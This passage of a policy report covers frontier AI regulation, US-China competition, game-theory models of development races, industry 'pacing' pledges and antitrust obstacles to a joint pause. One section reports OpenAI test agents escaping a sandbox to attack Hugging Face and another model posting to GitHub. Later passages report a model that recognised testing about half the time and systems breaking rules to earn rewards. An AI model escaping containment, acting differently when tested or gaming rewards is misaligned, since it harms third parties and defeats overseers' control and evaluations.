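# Regulating the Race to Build Frontier AI, and the Risk That Regulation Becomes a Tool of Political Control

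## Who builds frontier AI and who can regulate them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. As of late 2026, a handful of American companies build the strongest of these systems, and a larger group of Chinese companies is some months behind. Most of the rules that apply are new, and many are voluntary.

Competition may push developers to move faster than is safe, since a company or country that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals. Many people therefore look to national laws or international agreements to slow everyone at once. But whoever gains the power to restrain developers may abuse it. Officials could use it to punish critics or control what citizens read, and large companies could use it against smaller competitors.

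### What it takes to train a frontier model

A model of this kind consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the first stage of training, pre-training, a program has the model predict what comes next in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. It repeats this over a large part of the public internet. In post-training, the developer has the model attempt tasks, such as repairing software, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Computing has shifted quickly from pre-training to post-training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, with pre-training falling from 67% to 7%.

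Developers train and run frontier AI on thousands of specialised chips linked together in data centres. Analysts measure the processing power this takes, called compute, in operations or in chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 3.5 × 10²⁶, about seventeen times as many.

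Few organisations can pay for this. Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, projects that a single future training run could require $100 billion in capital. Chips are a bottleneck even for companies with the money, because they come from a short chain of suppliers led by NVIDIA and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Experienced researchers are scarce too. According to Qian, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

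A frontier model's weights are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without repeating the training. A developer that makes a model "open-weight" by publishing its weights for download cannot take them back, and users who run the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. A regulator therefore has a better chance of controlling a model before its weights exist, or while one company holds them, than after they are published.

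### The leading developers and the US-China gap

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field with their GPT, Claude and Gemini models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese developers that take turns near the top. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, lists the main Chinese developers as the internet giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is another start-up. Most of these companies publish their models' weights, which has made the models popular abroad, including in the United States, but brings in little revenue. China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

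Most estimates put the best Chinese models between six and nine months behind the best American ones:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, in data that run to about the end of 2025. The gap was never shorter than four months or longer than fourteen.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing unit, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026.
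- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could widen to nine months.

By contrast, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October 2026 that Chinese models trailed by only 3%, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports. The figure comes from a single set of tests, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. A gap in scores doesn't measure how many months behind a model is, and its size depends heavily on the test. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model scored 91% against 96% on a public set of science questions, but 42% against 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs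 in another programming language. The estimates in months are the better guide because they draw on many tests, though they date models by public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for a while.

American developers have roughly sixteen times as much compute as Chinese developers, yet tests show only a small gap between their models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk summarises, calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about thirteen months. It estimates that Chinese developers recover half of that lead through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The remaining lead of about six and a half months is close to the gap that the tests show. ChinaTalk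 acknowledges that the evidence for the estimate is thin.

### Recursive self-improvement and the incidents of 2026

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. In its full form, no humans are involved. It is plausible because AI research is mostly software work, so a model that can program on its own can help build its successor. If the successor is better at this work, the next round may go faster, leaving less time for safety testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that the beginnings of this process were already visible, according to The Indian Express.

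Amodei also pointed to an incident that July, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that act on a computer by themselves, could exploit software flaws. The agents broke out of the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain the test, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents started communicating with one another through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. In early July they compromised the program and caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to escape the sandbox.

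Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later. The immediate damage was limited, but the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes a separate case in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

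Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with harmful aims could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He and several rivals called for slower development. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued instead for openness and for giving defenders everywhere access to AI tools.

### Four regulatory tools

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or report information such as its safety policy, test results or accidents, but they don't require anyone to approve the model.

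Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. An official can refuse, and usually has some discretion over the reasons.

A compute or capability limit restricts how much processing power a developer may use, what its systems may be able to do, or how fast they may improve. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but it is an imperfect measure of it. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a cap at 10²⁶ would have blocked Grok 3 but allowed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scores well above Grok 3 on Epoch's own capabilities index. A compute threshold, by contrast, is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies, and that rule may require only disclosure.

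A ban forbids an activity no matter what precautions the developer takes. It can be narrow, like a ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons, or as broad as a halt to all frontier training.

### Who holds which powers

The European Commission has the clearest formal powers over the release of frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). These powers do not let it stop a training run in California. The Commission also has modest resources. Chatham House puts the budget for implementing and enforcing the Act at €1 billion, and describes the accompanying code of practice as non-binding and open to geopolitical pressure.

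The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". It also created a voluntary arrangement that lets the government examine these models for up to 30 days before release. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that the final order does not require government approval before release. Just Security argues that a compulsory licence would need a basis in statute, and that the order cites none.

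Export-control law gave the government stronger control over AI companies. On 12 June, the government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after concerns that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported.

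These events explain why the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the review arrangement voluntary in name only. The administration finalised the arrangement in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered. In practice, federal officials can delay or interrupt a release, but none of these measures gives them the power to stop training. According to Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the arrangement also does not restrict open-weight models once they are released.

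The federal government has little capacity to test AI models. CAISI, which the administration has since renamed, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The White House otherwise relies on companies to police themselves. Six of them signed a one-page accord on 29 September committing them to internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that Congress is considering a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act.

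California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. In September 2026 the state added a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom then asked his agencies to advise by 16 November on stricter measures, including on-site auditors and an emergency "kill switch", according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). As described in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the bill for New York's RAISE Act had much the same requirements as SB 53. On these descriptions, neither state requires developers to get permission to train or release a model.

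China's government can keep an AI product from the public. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank critical of such controls, describes a veto over which AI products citizens may use and what those products may say. This power over release covers political content as well as safety. Whether Beijing could also halt a training run depends less on licensing rules than on its general authority over companies. Chatham House calls China's AI labs state-directed, which suggests that an informal instruction might be enough.

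## The race between developers as a coordination problem

In a coordination problem, all parties could do better by acting together, but each has reason not to act alone. AI developers may face one, since whoever slows down alone can lose ground to rivals. Race dynamics are the pressure this puts on each developer to move faster or take less care. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives the example of Google, which reacted to ChatGPT's success by announcing that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted in developing language models.

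The word "race" covers several different situations, however, and a rule that would end one kind of race may do nothing about another.

### Three games that "race" can mean

Game theory studies choices whose results for each party also depend on what the others choose. Suppose developers A and B each decide between racing and restraint, which means taking the time that safety requires. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher is better, and the numbers are only illustrative.

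In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays whatever the other side does:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise even when it is sure the other will keep its own. Someone has to change the payoffs, and a fine of 2 for racing would be enough here, since racing alone would then bring 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 from holding back.

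A stag hunt, or assurance game, takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by matching B's choice. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. With these payoffs, A should choose restraint if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Trust in B, or good information about what B is doing, can therefore be enough for A to choose restraint.

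In chicken, the game of two drivers heading straight at each other, a collision is the worst result for both:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each side wants to race, but only if the other holds back. Each therefore has reason to convince the other that it will never stop, and disaster follows if both commit to racing. Mutual restraint needs enforcement here too, because either side could gain by breaking it.

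Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager argue that who should govern AI depends on the kind of problem developers face. If developers only need to coordinate, professional norms and voluntary standards may be enough. In 1975, for example, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. Their consensus shaped later standards in the field, although it did not prevent gene-edited babies. If developers face a prisoner's dilemma, states or international bodies have to offer rewards and impose sanctions. The three authors expect AI to be closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because commercial advances in AI quickly become military ones.

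The game that best describes the race depends largely on how bad the players think a disaster would be compared with losing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's, with a weight for the intensity of the rivalry. In this model, caution slows capability growth, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and every state cuts its safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would hit both sides, so the paper largely assumes its conclusion.

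*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the risk of catastrophe in its model. Two states can each pause or race, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe may exceed the value of winning. If both states fear losing the race more than catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. If they consider catastrophe worse than that, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. If they consider it worse still, both pause without any agreement. The leading state may also pause for fear of catastrophe while the state behind it races to overtake. Racing is most likely when the two are almost level. A pause is easier if the winner gains a smaller advantage or if the states have more doubt that superintelligence is possible.

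Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising. They cite expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the model depends on what governments believe, and these statements and polls are weak evidence of that. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

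### Racing to the precipice

The games above offer only two choices. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential model, each team chooses how careful to be. A team has a capability, *c*, and picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

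Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1. The weaker team gets nothing if its rival wins, so it is willing to drop all precautions, which gives it a score of 1.0. The stronger team has to match that score, so its safety level can be at most 0.4, and it wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

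If enmity falls to 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety at 0.8, for a score of 0.6. To beat that, the weaker team would have to cut its safety below 0.4, so winning would be worth less than 0.4 to it. Letting its rival win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it does not try. The chance of disaster falls to 20%. In general, the stronger team's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of only 0.1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 90%.

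The model works differently when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They then all choose the same level of safety. A small cut improves a team's chance of winning, but makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible capability. A high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. For μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average chances of disaster:

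| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, while adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. More teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Surprisingly, knowing a rival's capability can make the race more dangerous, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has reason to cut corners.

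Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and encouraging teams to merge. Merging would reduce the danger in most versions of the model, but it would also leave fewer groups in control of powerful AI.

### Luck, secrecy and losing teams

In the 2013 model, the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in score makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners raises a developer's chance of winning more.

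This also changes the result about knowledge. Learning about a rival can lead two close competitors to drop their precautions, but two distant ones may see little point in competing. Public knowledge is worse than secrecy only when the race is very decisive. In the plotted case, with enmity at 0.9, it becomes worse above a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 in score gives about a 65% chance of winning.

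A lead in frontier AI does not look especially decisive so far. Developers have repeatedly caught up with one another within months, and no lead has ended the race. Recursive self-improvement could change this if a small head start in automated AI research kept growing.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also considered races in which losing teams can cause a disaster. The danger is greater in these races because a team that takes more care slows only itself, while everyone shares the benefit. This version fits AI better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a developer can evidently do damage without winning the race.

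Hostility also affects the team that is behind. In the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### When regulating a race lowers welfare

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when restraining a race helps the racers themselves. In their model, teams need many rounds of work to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. Each round brings a small profit, and the first team to finish takes a large prize. Careful teams pay a cost every round. Careless teams work *s* times as fast, but run a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out their earnings. They also earn nothing in any round when they are caught. Over time, teams copy the strategies that earn the most.

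Suppose first that supremacy is close. With 100 rounds to go, a prize of 10,000 is worth 100 per round, so the profit of 4 per round hardly matters. Two careful teams share the prize, as do two careless teams, but the careless teams reach it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. The careful pair therefore does better if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is about 33% when careless teams are one and a half times as fast.

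A careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, however. Han and colleagues find that careful behaviour spreads by itself only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% in the same example. This leaves three possibilities:

- Above 78%, teams take care anyway, and regulation adds little.
- Between 33% and 78%, the teams would do better if all took care, but carelessness spreads. Regulation raises welfare.
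- Below 33%, the teams do better by being careless, and regulation that slows them lowers welfare.

Suppose the prize per round is 1 and ignore the small profits. At a risk of 60%, two careful teams get 0.5 each, and two careless teams get 0.3 each. If a careless team faces a careful one, the careless team gets 0.6 and the careful team gets nothing. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 70%, a careless team gets only 0.45 against a careful one, which makes the game a stag hunt, but carelessness still spreads.

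If supremacy is a million rounds away, the same prize adds only 0.01 per round, so speed matters much less than ordinary profits. A careless team that gets caught loses its market share to its careful rival, so teams tend to be careful even at some low levels of risk where they would all earn more by being bolder. In those cases, strict monitoring can reduce welfare, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking instead. The time to supremacy therefore determines whether a regulator should worry about too much risk-taking or too much caution. Whether supremacy is close or far away, adding teams widens the range of risk levels at which individual and collective interests conflict.

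"Welfare" in this model means the average payoff of the racers. After a setback, the careless team loses its earnings, and in some versions other racers are harmed too, but the model does not count harm to the public. A regulator who did count it would want to step in at risks far below 33%. The model is more useful as a warning that the right rule depends on the risk and the time remaining, neither of which anyone can measure well.

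The timing of the risk can also mislead the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tests how language models play a race game, uses a newer two-company design by Domingos and Han. In this design, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and earns more in every round, so a company that looks only one round ahead will always choose it. The possible loss comes only at the end, when a company may forfeit everything it has earned.

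### When firms might slow down without being forced

In September 2026, Amodei and other executives called for "pacing", a deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) then asked, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whether profit-seeking firms would ever do this by themselves. They model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge.

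If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a shared slow pace, or "pacing". If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either is possible, much as in a stag hunt. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety knowledge and waits. Two firms level with each other and with safety knowledge advance together at the speed of safety research.

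Faster safety research favours pacing, but even research that almost keeps up with full-speed development does not rule out a race. The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits, and the danger to those profits may not be high enough to sustain pacing. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to others.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break the shared pace. Developers can already do this to some extent, because they often keep their strongest models in-house for months. The 2013 finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge is dangerous seems to contradict this result, but it comes from a model of a single contest in which teams choose their precautions once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms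 watch each other continuously and can respond to a sudden sprint. Competition between AI companies looks more like this continuing contest, which is a reason to favour openness unless one final sprint could settle everything.

### Is there a race at all?

Some critics reject the premise that AI development is a race. The race to the Moon had an end point, but Scott (2025) argues in *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance* that no single achievement in AI would signal victory. Even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, has no agreed definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses no common definition of the race. In a separate article, Jim Mitre, who co-edited the volume, and Colin Kahl describe five races between the United States and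 China alone.

The competitors may also want different things. Turbov's *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) says that Washington measures leadership by computing scale, market value and test scores, while Beijing measures it by how widely the economy and public services use AI. There may also be more than two competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two equals but concedes that private companies and smaller states could turn it into a contest among many.

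These objections weaken models in which the winner takes everything, but they do not remove the pressure to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no finish line, each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's capability grows. The firms still race when the risk is low.

Turbov also studied 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and found that very different organisations had arrived at similar priorities, such as accountability, data protection and help for workers. This suggests that countries can cooperate on how people use AI. It is much weaker evidence on whether they would slow its development, because these bodies do not train frontier models and slower development is not among the shared priorities he lists.

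Other critics accept that a race is possible but argue that talk of one could cause it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They see no secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and little in Chinese public statements to suggest such a goal. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship some powerful chips to China. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the claim that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to people and companies linked to the United States, many of them in the technology industry. If that claim becomes widely believed, China may conclude that it has to race.

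There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. One company's plan does not establish what the Chinese government wants, but American officials can hardly be expected to ignore it.

Fear that a rival will race can create a race in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side races whatever it believes about the other. In the stag hunt above, a developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back will race, even if the rival was ready to do so.

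The United States has overestimated its rivals in past arms races. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By 1961, when the US government learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. The United States kept building anyway and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

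Experts disagree about the remedy for such misjudgements. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period before AGI when states have to guess at their rivals' capabilities, and argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage answers in the same volume that speed itself leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's point about guesswork supports transparency better than it supports speed, because governments could share information without developing AI faster.

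### The dangers of winning

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks for a country that races to build superintelligence. It may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the system it builds. A war or a loss of control would hurt the winner too.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. A state that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious flashpoint.

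The three authors also see reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons to deter an attack. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike against a nuclear power reliable, because no attacker could test such a strike in advance and the defender could use decoys and other countermeasures. If he is right, winning the race is worth less than its supporters think, though leaders might still act on a mistaken belief that it is worth everything.

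The argument about losing control starts from the claim that developers can build advanced AI faster and more easily if they disregard safety. A race shortens the time for safety research, draws money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy, which makes joint research harder. The least careful developer may then finish first. If its system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and is too capable for them to stop, every country suffers, including the one that built it. The likelihood of this outcome is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues point to current systems that knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training. They also quote a 2023 review that found it hard to be confident either that such systems pose a large threat to human survival or that they pose none.

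In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued instead that the United States should race, because a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. The 2013 model, in which the leader's safety rises with its lead, partly supports him. But a lead over China does not relieve the pressure that American companies put on one another. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan works only if China does not attack before the United States builds superintelligence, and if the United States then uses its lead to work on safety. They also warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator come to power in the United States.

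One recommendation is that countries share what they learn about controlling AI, even while they compete, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, even though the two countries were aiming these weapons at each other.

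## Slowing down by company agreement or national law

Developers could in principle end the race by agreeing to slow down. In 2026 many of the people who run frontier AI companies called for a slowdown. So far the companies have held back only briefly, and American competition law may forbid them to coordinate a slowdown. Congress could pass a law binding every American developer, but not developers in China.

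### What the companies promised and what they released

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them have signed. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

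The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that they were asking only for preparation for a change of pace. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore endorse the request without changing their plans. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also favour preparing now, through steps that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown.

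In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to slow the improvement of their models, though not to halt training. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little about such dangers from them. Today's models do show these problems, and he believes an extra year or two to study them would greatly reduce the risk.

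His plan has three steps. Frontier companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wanted companies to start setting standards at once because, as The Indian Express quotes him, "passing laws can take time".

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support. Their commitments were more limited. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* says that Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

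Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* records. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). None of this broke a promise, since Amodei had not proposed stopping releases. Anthropic also told investors in its share sale prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

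Companies sometimes hold back. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. In September, OpenAI dropped the launch of Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

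OpenAI's restraint has limits. Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it even though the testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe. Rodriguez adds that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

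On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well it behaves as its developers intend. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow.

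Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Its median estimate was two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This figure is much smaller because a company can keep improving its methods and running smaller experiments while one large training run is delayed, and its rivals aren't delayed at all.

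A few days matter little on the group's own timetable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They brought their forecast forward after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times.

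The delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence.

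### Why competition law may forbid a joint pause

A joint pause would put each company at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone, because its rivals would stop too. Anthropic wrote earlier in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against a joint pause.

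Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a pause takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

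The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told and stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Felstead compares three versions:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. There is also little reason to expect others to follow. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause and gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused.
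- If the companies sign a formal agreement, a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output.
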